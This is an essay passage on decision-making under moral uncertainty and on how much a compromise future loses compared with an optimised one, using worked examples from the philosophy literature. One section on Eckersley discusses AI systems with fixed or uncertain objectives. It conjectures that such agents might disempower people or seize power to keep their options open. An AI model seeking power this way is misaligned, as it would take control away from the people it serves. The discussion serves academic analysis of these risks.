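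If hedonism is true, the decadent life is better than the middle path. If the other view is true, the secluded life is better. So Rebecca knows that the middle path is not the best life open to her under either theory, but it still seems the obvious choice.

This bears on the weaker form of premise 2 of the original argument, the claim that nobody can coherently want an outcome while judging an available alternative to be better. Rebecca judges that *some* alternative is better, but she doesn't judge this of any particular one. MacAskill and colleagues draw the same distinction for right and wrong. They think a conscientious person may knowingly do something slightly wrong to avoid risking something terrible, but won't choose it over an act she believes to be right. The objector's principle is plausible only for alternatives that the person can identify as better, and under moral uncertainty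 there may be none. Someone can therefore coherently want an outcome that she knows to be less optimised by the true standard.

Rebecca's middle path is almost as good as the best option on either theory. Nadia's mixed town is a riskier compromise, and whether it is her best choice depends on how the theories' scores compare.

### Comparing scales between theories

The totals in Nadia's table are correct only if ten points of pleasure on hedonism matter as much as ten points of self-government on the autonomy view. If hedonism's scale were larger by a factor of *k*, the pleasure town would total 40*k* + 1.75 and the mixed town 24*k* + 38.5, so the pleasure town would be ahead once *k* passed about 2.3. Nadia could therefore have to change her choice even if her credences and every theory's ranking of the towns stayed the same.

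Sometimes two theories have enough in common to suggest a value for *k*, but even then they can suggest more than one. *Moral Uncertainty* compares a simplified version of ordinary morality, on which killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, with a rival theory on which the two are equally bad. On the rival theory, letting someone die might be as bad as killing is on ordinary morality, or killing might be only as bad as letting someone die is on ordinary morality. Both versions of the rival theory give the same verdicts, but the stakes in the first are 1,000 times those in the second.

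Another approach gives each theory equal influence by rescaling the scores so that every theory's scores have the same spread. If Nadia measures spread by the standard deviation, the mixed town still ranks first, and multiplying hedonism's scores by any factor makes no difference because the rescaling cancels it.

But the spread depends on which options are on the list. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes Abdullah, who awards grants and is unsure whether animals matter morally. One applicant wants to give cash to poor communities, another to promote veganism and a third to eradicate a disease. A fourth wants to inject rats with huge numbers of randomly chosen chemicals in the hope of learning about migraine.

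| Project | All species matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah has equal credence in the two views and equalises their standard deviations over the first three projects, disease eradication comes first. When he adds the rat experiments, cash transfers move slightly ahead, although he was never going to fund the experiments. Their score of −50 widens the spread of the first column, so the differences between its other scores count for less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that no other option beats on every view, which would exclude the experiments.

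MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord hold that the right method for deciding under moral uncertainty depends on how much information the moral theories provide. Some theories only rank options. Others also specify how much better one option is than another, and only some of those allow the differences to be compared across theories.

### Fanaticism

An unlikely theory can determine the decision if its scale is large enough. Suppose Nadia's credence in hedonism falls to 0.01, while the other two views keep their relative shares. If hedonism's scale is more than about 150 times theirs, the pleasure town still wins, even though she is 99% sure that hedonism is false. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*, which means letting a theory or result of tiny probability settle a choice because the stakes attached to it are enormous.

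*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the room on the right. The room on the left is shut, and there is an even chance that four people are inside. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, on which it should go left because it can expect to save two lives, and 0.01 in a theory with a near-absolute duty to save someone in plain view. Going left scores −1 on the utilitarian theory and −10,000 on the other, while going right scores −2 and −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for going left and −11.98 for going right, so the robot goes right.

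Infinite stakes raise a worse problem still. If someone has any credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, she must never lie, even to save lives. But she should presumably also have some tiny credence in a theory on which failing to save those lives is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely bad, so expected choiceworthiness can no longer rank them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts creates the same problem, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven reserved for churchgoers. They think that whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty as well.

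Szabo and colleagues propose choosing the option with the highest *median* score instead. An option's median is the score at which the credences behind its scores, added up from the lowest score to the highest, reach half. Under this rule, the robot goes left. Nadia's three medians are 5, 40 and 60, so she builds the mixed town, and the pleasure town can't win however large hedonism's scale becomes.

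The median rule has its own faults. A theory with a credence of 0.51 always determines the choice, even if the remaining 0.49 is in a theory on which the result is an atrocity. A larger scale for hedonism can also still affect Nadia's choice perversely. If the scale is more than 14 times as large, the rule selects the town of many goods, which is the worst of the three according to hedonism.

Fanaticism may not always be a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects feel nothing. But about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, so she gives nearly all her time and money to reducing their suffering. Many people would think she has made a mistake, but they might say the same of someone who ignores a possible vast moral catastrophe just because the chance of it is small.

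### When uncertainty favours a split

People often assume that anyone torn between moral views should compromise. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't generally support this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who has a fund to divide between fighting poverty and helping animals. Suppose he has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which only the money for poverty does any good, and 0.4 in one on which only the money for animals does. If he gives a share *x* to poverty and each extra pound does as much good as the last, the expected choiceworthiness is

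0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*

This rises until *x* = 1, so he should give everything to poverty, which scores 0.6. An even split would score 0.5.

The answer changes if each extra pound does less good than the last. Suppose that the good done is the square root of the share. James then maximises

0.6√*x* + 0.4√(1 − *x*)

The best split gives about 69% to poverty and 31% to animals, and scores 0.72, compared with 0.60 for giving everything to poverty. The first few pounds for animals do so much good, if they do any, that they are worth more than the last few for poverty. So James should compromise because of diminishing returns, and his moral uncertainty gives him a second cause to fund. The mixed town wins for a similar reason. It keeps 60% of what is possible under hedonism and under the many-goods view, much more than Nadia would get by tossing a coin between the best town under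 each view.

*Bargaining* approaches recommend a split even without diminishing returns. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as if they were parties negotiating over what James does, and use a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. Each party's gain is what it gets above a *disagreement point*, the result if negotiations fail. The weighted version maximises

(gain on theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain on theory 2)^(credence in theory 2)

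If disagreement means that each theory gets nothing, James maximises *x*^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4 by setting *x* to 0.6. He therefore divides the fund 60 to 40, in line with his credences.

This matches how many donors feel. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar donor, who is torn between global health charities and charities for the future, and finds it plausible at first sight that she should give 60% to global health. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) considers a related approach in which each moral theory receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and representatives of the theories then bargain.

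But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that, when value is linear, Nash's solution rates a 60–40 split between poverty and animals no higher than a lottery that gives the whole fund to poverty with probability 0.6 and to animals otherwise. Few people who want to divide a fund would be just as happy with the lottery, so Nash's solution doesn't capture their reason for dividing it.

Nash's solution can also depend on whether someone considers her choices together or separately. Suppose Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is a much better use of the money. On common-sense morality, the killing is terrible,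 and giving to the homeless is slightly better. If she considers the two choices separately, then under Nash's solution she should toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is nearly ideal on both theories.

There is also no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call the question open.

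### Favourite theories and moral parliaments

A simpler rule, which allows no hedging, is to follow the theory one finds most likely. Nadia would follow hedonism and build the pleasure town. Her choice also depends on how she counts theories. If she divides her 0.40 equally between two versions of hedonism, the theory with many goods becomes her most likely one, and she would build a different town, even though both versions of hedonism agree about all three towns.

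Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, count two theories as one if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. Since most variants of a theory differ in some rare case, this would leave her with a huge number of theories and a tiny credence in each. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of someone with a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of a more egalitarian theory. The rule would require her to act as a utilitarian even when all 98 versions condemn the act.

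She could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, which doesn't depend on how she counts theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares these rules using the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. Kira has a credence of 0.40 that only human welfare matters, 0.30 that vertebrates' welfare matters too, 0.10 that all animals' welfare does, and 0.20 in a strict rule against pork. She can order a pork pie, which she would enjoy most, linguine with clams, or lentil curry. On her favourite theory, she should have the pie. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, with a probability of 0.50. The curry has a probability of only 0.30, but it is the only dish that isn't seriously wrong on any of the theories.

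Newberry and Ord think she should probably order the curry. They develop Nick Bostrom's idea of a *moral parliament*, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large party has a reason to bargain with a small one. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so an option with hardly any support can't win by luck. Newberry and Ord point out that because the delegates are imaginary, we can suppose they never discover this, as real politicians soon would.

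Nadia's parliament has 40 delegates for hedonism, 35 for many goods and 25 for autonomy. If each delegate voted for her favourite town, the lottery would be worth 56.75 to the hedonists, 52 to the delegates for many goods and 31.5 to those for autonomy. The mixed town is worth 60, 60 and 70 to them, so everyone does better by agreeing to it. Hedonism's scale makes no difference, because no delegate compares her scores with anyone else's. But if the mixed town were worth only 50 to the hedonists, the lottery would be worth about 54 to them and they could reasonably reject the compromise.

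The parliament avoids fanaticism but can make inconsistent choices. Suppose Nadia had three equally likely theories that ranked three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the delegates would vote for A over B, two thirds for B over C, and two thirds for C over A. Her choices could then go in a circle, like those of the professor whom the corrupt dean could charge for every move. She could avoid this by putting every decision of her life to a single vote, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord think some such drawback is almost unavoidable. Nick Beckstead has shown that any way of dealing with uncertainty is either fanatical, so timid that following it means refusing enormous gains for a slightly safer bet, or liable to go in circles.

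### The value of waiting

A person who is unsure which outcome is best can also put off the decision and try to find out. Suppose the best choice is worth 100 and any other is worth nothing. If Nadia acts now, she has a 0.6 chance of being right, which is worth 60 on average. If she waits, she loses 10% of the value but raises her chance of being right to 0.8:

0.8 × 90 = 72

So she should wait. An outcome that nobody has yet optimised for anything can be worth keeping because people can still turn it into something better.

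We can also calculate how much learning is worth in the original example. If Nadia could find out for certain which theory was true before she built anything, she would choose a town worth 100, 100 or 70, depending on the answer. The average is

0.40 × 100 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 70 = 92.5

Without this knowledge, the best she can do is 62.5. Knowing the truth would therefore be worth up to 30 points to her.

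MacAskill and colleagues apply the same method to a foundation with $10 million to give away. Its head can spend the money on malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy life, or on getting hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral importance, but if they do, the hen campaign would be worth the equivalent of 3.8 million years of healthy human life. Nets are the better choice on average, since 1% of 3.8 million is only 38,000. But if she could find out whether the hens' conditions matter, she would have a 1% chance of learning that she should switch, which would gain the equivalent of 3.7 million years. That chance is worth 37,000 years. Nets provide a year of healthy life for $100, so she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out. If the cost had to come out of the $10 million, she should still be willing to spend up to $2.7 million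 of it.

These figures are for perfect information, which we rarely have in moral philosophy, but even imperfect information can justify keeping an option open. Suppose hedonism's scale is three times as large as in the table, so that the pleasure town scores 121.75 and the mixed town 110.5. Suppose also that the pleasure town is permanent, while the residents of the mixed town have an even chance of discovering the true theory and rebuilding, at no cost, in the way it recommends. The mixed town's expected score then rises to 141.5, which makes it the better choice even though it would score lower if both towns were permanent.

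This kind of reasoning leads some philosophers to propose a long period of reflection before humanity commits itself to one future. But the reasoning fails in several cases. If waiting lost Nadia more than 25% of the value, instead of 10%, she should act now. She may also learn too little. With a 10% loss, her chance of being right has to rise above two thirds for waiting to be worthwhile, and if it stays at 0.6 she ends up with 54 instead of 60. What she learns is also useless if she would make the same choice anyway, or if someone else builds the town while she is thinking. And people's moral views can get worse. If propaganda or habit lowers her chance of being right to 0.5, waiting leaves her with 45.

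### When plausible principles conflict

One reason to expect moral uncertainty to last is that principles almost everyone accepts can contradict one another. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several results of this kind about populations of different sizes. In a simple version, suppose a million people have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 90, where 0 is a life on the border of being worth living.

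1. Raise the million to 91 and add 100 million people at level 1. Everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives are worth living, so the outcome is not worse.
2. Put all 101 million people at level 2. Total welfare rises and nobody is worse off than anyone else, so this is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to level 3, which is clearly better.
4. But the original million had excellent lives, and a population like that seems at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

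The first three steps imply that the population of 101 million people at level 3 is better than the original population of one million, which contradicts step 4. No complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy all four principles.

Eckersley (2019) concluded in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that any system, whether a computer program or a rigid bureaucracy, must violate at least one such principle if it makes important decisions about people's lives by maximising a fixed objective function. Some philosophers accept this and give up a principle, usually the one in step 4. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build any of these choices into a powerful system while people disagree so much, so he proposed making its objectives uncertain.

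He considered two ways to do this. One is to leave some outcomes unranked. Leaving out a single comparison isn't enough, because the other three together would settle it. If steps 1 to 3 definitely hold, the large population is definitely better, and step 4 is false rather than uncertain. At least two of the comparisons must therefore be uncertain.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability. In a cycle of *n* steps, at least one step must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being wrong. The example has four steps, so that probability is at least 25%. If every step had less than a 25% chance of being wrong, there would be some chance that all four were right together, which is impossible.

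Eckersley suggested that a system that can't rank its options might do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do research to break the tie, though he thought none of these was ideal. If the system can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could act only when one is likely enough, and otherwise ask for help. He also conjectured that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disempower other people, because they might interfere. He expected agents with uncertain objectives to do this only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives.

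He offered no proof of the conjectures, and there is a reason to doubt the one about uncertain agents. An agent that doesn't know which objective is right may still expect money and power to help with almost all of them, so it could seize control to keep its options open. The theorems also don't show that anyone ought to be uncertain, since a person can consistently reject one principle outright. An agent that assigns probabilities to different objectives can average over them, as Nadia does, but if it then maximises the average, it has a fixed objective function again.

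### A higher-order optimum

The objector can make the same point about Nadia. The mixed town has the highest number in the last column of the table, so it is the optimum of a higher-order function that takes all her moral theories into account. She therefore wants the *most* optimised outcome after all.

This is correct if she maximises expected choiceworthiness. It is also correct for Nash's solution, because maximising that product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. It doesn't always hold for a moral parliament, because when the votes form a cycle, no single ranking of the options matches the parliament's decisions, though few people would regard that as an advantage.

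But the higher-order function is a measure, and the mixed town is optimised for it. It partly reflects Nadia's own state of mind. If her credence in hedonism rose to 0.80, with 0.10 in each of the other views, the pleasure town would become the optimum, with 80.5 against 61 for the mixed one. The towns would be the same, and so would how good they really are. So the objector can use the last column to show only that the mixed town is the most reasonable choice for someone with Nadia's beliefs, not that it is the best outcome.

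The higher-order function can also be wrong, like other measures. It leaves out any moral theory that nobody has thought of yet, and Nadia may have misjudged her credences or the theories' scales. Karnofsky's warning about maximising without being sure of the right target therefore applies here too. A planner who searched through millions of towns for the highest expected choiceworthiness might find one whose score came from a theory with a credence of 0.001 and a badly overestimated scale.

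"Less optimised" has a clear meaning here too. The mixed town is less optimised for hedonism than the pleasure town, and less optimised for the many-goods view than the town of many goods. People who say they don't want a future designed around one formula may have this in mind. Their wish is coherent, and if their credences are anything like Nadia's, it is also well supported.

This reason to prefer the mixed town depends on their staying uncertain. If Nadia learned that hedonism was true, moral uncertainty would no longer give her a reason to prefer it. If she still preferred it, she would be giving up 40 points out of 100 for some other reason.

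## How much a less optimised future would lose

Nadia's mixed town scored at least 60 out of 100 on each of her three theories, so she could settle for it without losing very much, whichever theory was true. Whether humanity could settle for a similar compromise depends on how far pleasant, free and undesigned futures fall short of the best ones.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes an imagined future called *common-sense utopia* as a test case. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

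MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such futures with a *best feasible future*, one in which things go better than in 99.99% of the ways they might go. They give this future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. They value futures in between by comparing them with gambles between the two, so a future as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction is worth 0.8. A eutopia is worth at least 0.9, and a *mostly-great* future at least 0.5.

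It isn't obvious that common-sense utopia falls below 0.5. If it did, we should give it up for a gamble with a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction, but few people would accept that gamble.

A moral view is *easygoing* if a wide range of likely futures count as mostly great, and *fussy* if very few do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a view is fussy, roughly, if the chance of a mostly great future by its standards is below 1%, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. Someone who thinks what matters is for people to live as they wish has an easygoing view, and will regard common-sense utopia as mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

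### How one flaw could cost most of the value

A society can make a terrible mistake without noticing it. Since farming began, most people have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or some other grave wrong, and often even the victims did not see it as wrong.

People in common-sense utopia could make mistakes of this kind. They might own digital minds and treat them as software, even though these minds can be well or badly off. If they gave digital minds the vote instead, a fast-growing digital population might soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

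Technology could also separate goods that now go together. Hedonists and their opponents mostly agree about how to help people today, because health and money are useful for both pleasure and achievement. A more advanced society could use its resources to create blissful beings who have no friends and understand nothing, or to support accomplished people with far less bliss overall. Either way, one side would think the society had wasted most of what was possible.

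MacAskill and Moorhouse model the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If the value of a future were the average of the five factors instead, it would average 0.5.

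| | Factors multiplied | Factors averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a future, on average | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Value at the 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Chance of reaching half the value at the 99.9th percentile | 1.6% | 69% |

The model makes good futures rare because it multiplies its factors together, which implies that a zero on one makes the others worthless. This is plausible in some cases. Someone with severe depression may have money, friends and good health and still be much closer to an average life than to the best one. But if common-sense utopia produced no great art, few people would say it had lost nearly all its value.

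### Filling the universe

On a *linear* view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. The total view in population ethics, on which a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is roughly linear. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

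Common-sense utopia does much worse, because MacAskill and Moorhouse assume it stays within the solar system. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so common-sense utopia would achieve about one part in 10²² of the achievable value. On a linear view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

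A society could fill every galaxy and still fall far short of the best possible future. On a linear view, that future puts as many resources as possible into whichever use yields the most value per unit. If that use is far better than nearly all the others, a universe full of free and happy people might contain only a small fraction of the value it could have.

Some evidence suggests that experiences differ this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

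There is also evidence against the view that a few uses of resources are far better than the rest. The perceived strength of light and sound grows only with the logarithm of their physical strength, and pleasure may behave similarly. *Beyond Existential Risk* also describes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten years that are neither good nor bad otherwise. Most people would probably take the first, which suggests that they don't regard the best possible experience as a thousand times better than the best they have known. But evolution didn't shape people to be as happy as possible, so they may be unable to imagine what they would be missing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the view is probably right, while *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism.

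### Views with an upper limit

Many people will reject linear views because they don't believe that a second happy galaxy adds as much as the first. On a *bounded* view, value has a maximum, and further goods add less and less as the total approaches it. Common-sense utopia might then already be close to the maximum.

Views on which value has an upper limit differ in what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other beings, humanity's contribution is tiny in comparison. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice such a view is nearly linear in the value humanity adds.

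*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) proves results of this kind for several theories, including average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add a hundred billion people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, raising them gives an average of 2, while adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average above 1.5. Now suppose a quadrillion other beings also exist, with an average welfare of 1. Raising the ten billion increases the average by about 0.00001, but adding the hundred billion increases it by about 0.00005. The average utilitarian now prefers the larger population, as the total utilitarian does. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes animals and everyone who lived in the past, is much larger than the present human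 population.

The limit might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Suppose the value of *x* common-sense utopias is *x*/(1 + *x*), so one is worth 0.5 and no number is worth more than 1. Suppose also that a civilisation fills 10²² star systems with common-sense utopias, except for a few that contain equally intense misery. The value of this future depends on whether we apply the formula to the goods and the bads separately and then subtract, or subtract first and apply it to what is left.

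| Star systems full of misery | Formula applied separately | Formula applied to the net total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

If the formula is applied to goods and bads separately, two bad star systems out of 10²² are enough to stop the future from being mostly great. If it is applied to the net total, a mostly great future is easy to reach, but the results are strange. If a million happy galaxies exactly offset a million miserable ones, the future is worth nothing, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes it mostly great.

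It is also hard to believe that badness has a limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a solar system full of beings in agony, and a technology that would either end their world painlessly or make it ten times larger. If ten times as much agony is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. But if badness has no limit while goodness does, a future that used every star to produce suffering could be about 10²² times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of such a future would then make extinction better than survival.

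Limits on the value of the difference humanity makes are also flawed because they can favour one option even when another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness and a better chance of reaching some. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that bounded views are easygoing only in a narrow and rather implausible form.

These are good objections to the formulas, but someone may still be more confident that common-sense utopia is better than a 40% risk of extinction than they are of any general theory of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this confidence could be an illusion. People often expect one more achievement to make their lives nearly perfect, then find that much is still missing. Our judgements of future societies may be wrong in the same way. This is a reason to doubt the intuition, but our judgements about galaxies full of people are at least as far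 from ordinary experience.

### What someone unsure should conclude

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider someone who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views. The first sets no limits on value, the second limits goodness but not badness, and the third limits both. In their illustration, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia only just counts as mostly great.

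This average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that implausible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this assumption, the discovery should have reduced the unlimited view's weight in ordinary decisions by a factor of more than a billion.

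Changing how we compare value across moral views can reverse the choice between two plans. A cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. A bolder plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious plan is much better if extinction and the best future are equally far apart on every view, and slightly better if value varies equally on every view. But the bolder plan is much better if we match the scales wherever two views seem to agree, for instance about how bad suffering is.

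MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no firm conclusion, though they think the unlimited view should usually count for more when every option is better than extinction. Giving it more weight brings back the problem of fanaticism, since someone can always think of a view with even higher stakes.

### Whether somebody has to aim at it

If only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, humanity is unlikely to reach one by accident. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that a society that did reach one would presumably have "deliberately optimised towards it". If they are right, a future that nobody steers towards the best outcome would probably lose most of the value that was possible.

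People can be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies this point to the future. After working through its arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% to between 5% and 10% of what it might be.

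A good future might come about without anyone aiming for it, just as evolution produced wings without an engineer and people who mostly wanted money for themselves have made the world much richer. But self-interest gives nobody a reason to create happy people who would be of no use to them, and it may give them a reason to create digital servants with poor lives. Greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes might earn.

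### If the numbers have gaps

The values between 0 and 1 are defined only for views that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and set other views aside.

Suppose someone prefers common-sense utopia to any gamble with less than a 30% chance of eutopia, prefers the gamble when the chance is above 90%, and can't rank the two when the chance is in between. Common-sense utopia then has no exact value for her, so it would be wrong to say either that she would lose more than half of what was possible by settling for it or that she would lose less.

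But she still prefers eutopia when both futures are certain, so the gap gives her no reason to want the lesser one, as with Kay's holidays. The gap would matter more if she also couldn't rank common-sense utopia against the supposed eutopia, perhaps because one has more freedom and the other more joy.

### Risk aversion

Another reply is that eutopia is much better but not worth risking common-sense utopia for. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50, but it seems quite rational for her to choose the first.

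The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* allows this. It gives worse results more weight than their probability and better results less weight. In a gamble between a prize and nothing, the chance *p* of the prize gets a weight of *p*ᵏ, where *k* is greater than 1 for a risk-averse person. If *k* is 1.5, an even chance counts as about 0.35, so Sheila would take 36 certain birds over the gamble.

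Suppose common-sense utopia is 40% as good as eutopia. A risk-neutral person would give it up for any gamble between eutopia and extinction with more than a 40% chance of eutopia. A moderately risk-averse person, with *k* at 1.5, would need more than a 54% chance. But if common-sense utopia has only one part in 10²² of eutopia's value, as it might on a linear view, even she should give it up for a chance of about two in a thousand trillion. Moderate risk aversion is therefore a reason to settle for common-sense utopia only if it is fairly close to eutopia in value.

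Buchak's theory gives up the independence axiom, so people who accept the theory can't infer the value of a future directly from the gambles they would take. Alarmingly, it can also imply that a moderately risk-averse person should prefer to hasten human extinction when terrible futures are possible. In Pettigrew's model, which counts only human pleasure and pain, a long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and an equally long miserable one has a probability of one in ten million. With *k* at 1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about one in 32 million and the miserable one about one in seven million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, and the miserable one's greater weight makes that worse overall than hastening extinction.

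Pettigrew argues that this may apply even to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous slope. Five would take the risk and three would not, and she can't ask them. He thinks she should turn back, because someone choosing for others should give extra weight to those who fear the risk.

Pettigrew's result depends on what makes a future good. If art and knowledge made the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable, someone with a *k* of 1.5 would favour survival again. Pettigrew doesn't decide whether to accept the conclusion or reject one of its assumptions. Either way, risk aversion is a safer guide when common-sense utopia is guaranteed than when survival carries some risk of horror.

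### Nearly the same values, very different futures

Someone whose values are slightly wrong can also easily miss a narrow target. *Good v. Optimal Futures* points out that people who agree about almost everything may want very different optimal futures. Filling the galaxy with simulated minds might be far better than anything else if they can have good lives, but it would be worthless if they feel nothing. Two people who define pleasure slightly differently might also want very different things if each tried to produce as much of it as possible.

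*Convergence and Compromise* compares people with different moral views to walkers who set out from the same place. After ten metres they will still be close together, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Today's moral agreement may be like the first ten metres, since most people want less disease and poverty whatever else they value.

The argument for aiming at a near-best future is also a warning. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth only 0.1, and a designer's idea of the good is almost right. If one mistaken assumption makes the designer's chosen future worth 0.01, people would have done better to settle for common-sense utopia. The argument for fussiness shows that the right target matters enormously, but it gives no reason to trust a particular designer to choose it.

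*Good v. Optimal Futures* still allows that trying to improve the future may be worth more than trying to ensure that there is one. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, and a 1% chance of choosing an optimal future if it survives. Raising the 1% to 2% would raise the overall probability of an optimal future by 0.5 percentage points, while raising the 50% to 51% would raise it by only 0.01. But survival is useful to people with almost any values, so they can work on it together, whereas making one person's optimal future more likely can make another's less likely.

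### Futures between worthless and best

This would matter little if every future were bound to be either nearly worthless or nearly the best. Nick Bostrom has suggested that people who want to do the most impartial good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He thought many sufficiently good civilisations might eventually become optimal.

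*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that there is a serious possibility of a future whose value falls somewhere between almost nothing and the maximum. Different groups may divide the resources of space, and only some of them may use their share well. Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, the value of the future could then depend on what share of resources is put to that use. The division could last, because star systems are so far apart that they may be easy to defend. A permanent dictator could also produce a society of almost any quality.

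Uncertainty supports the same conclusion. If someone gives some credence to a theory on which all futures fall into two groups, and some to a theory on which they don't, they should not expect just two groups. This argument fails if the stakes are much higher on the first theory, but *Beyond Existential Risk* finds no good general reason to think they are. The paper doesn't estimate how likely futures between the two groups are.

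Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. If a surviving civilisation without that government is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it. Under Bostrom's rule, we should choose the government, even though the loss of quality outweighs the gain in safety.

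### Many communities

Several people have proposed ways to avoid optimising the whole future for one conception of the good. Robert Nozick proposed one in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He thought people differ too much for any single society to be best for everyone. In his framework, people can found whatever communities they like, including very strict ones, provided that nobody has to join and members can leave.

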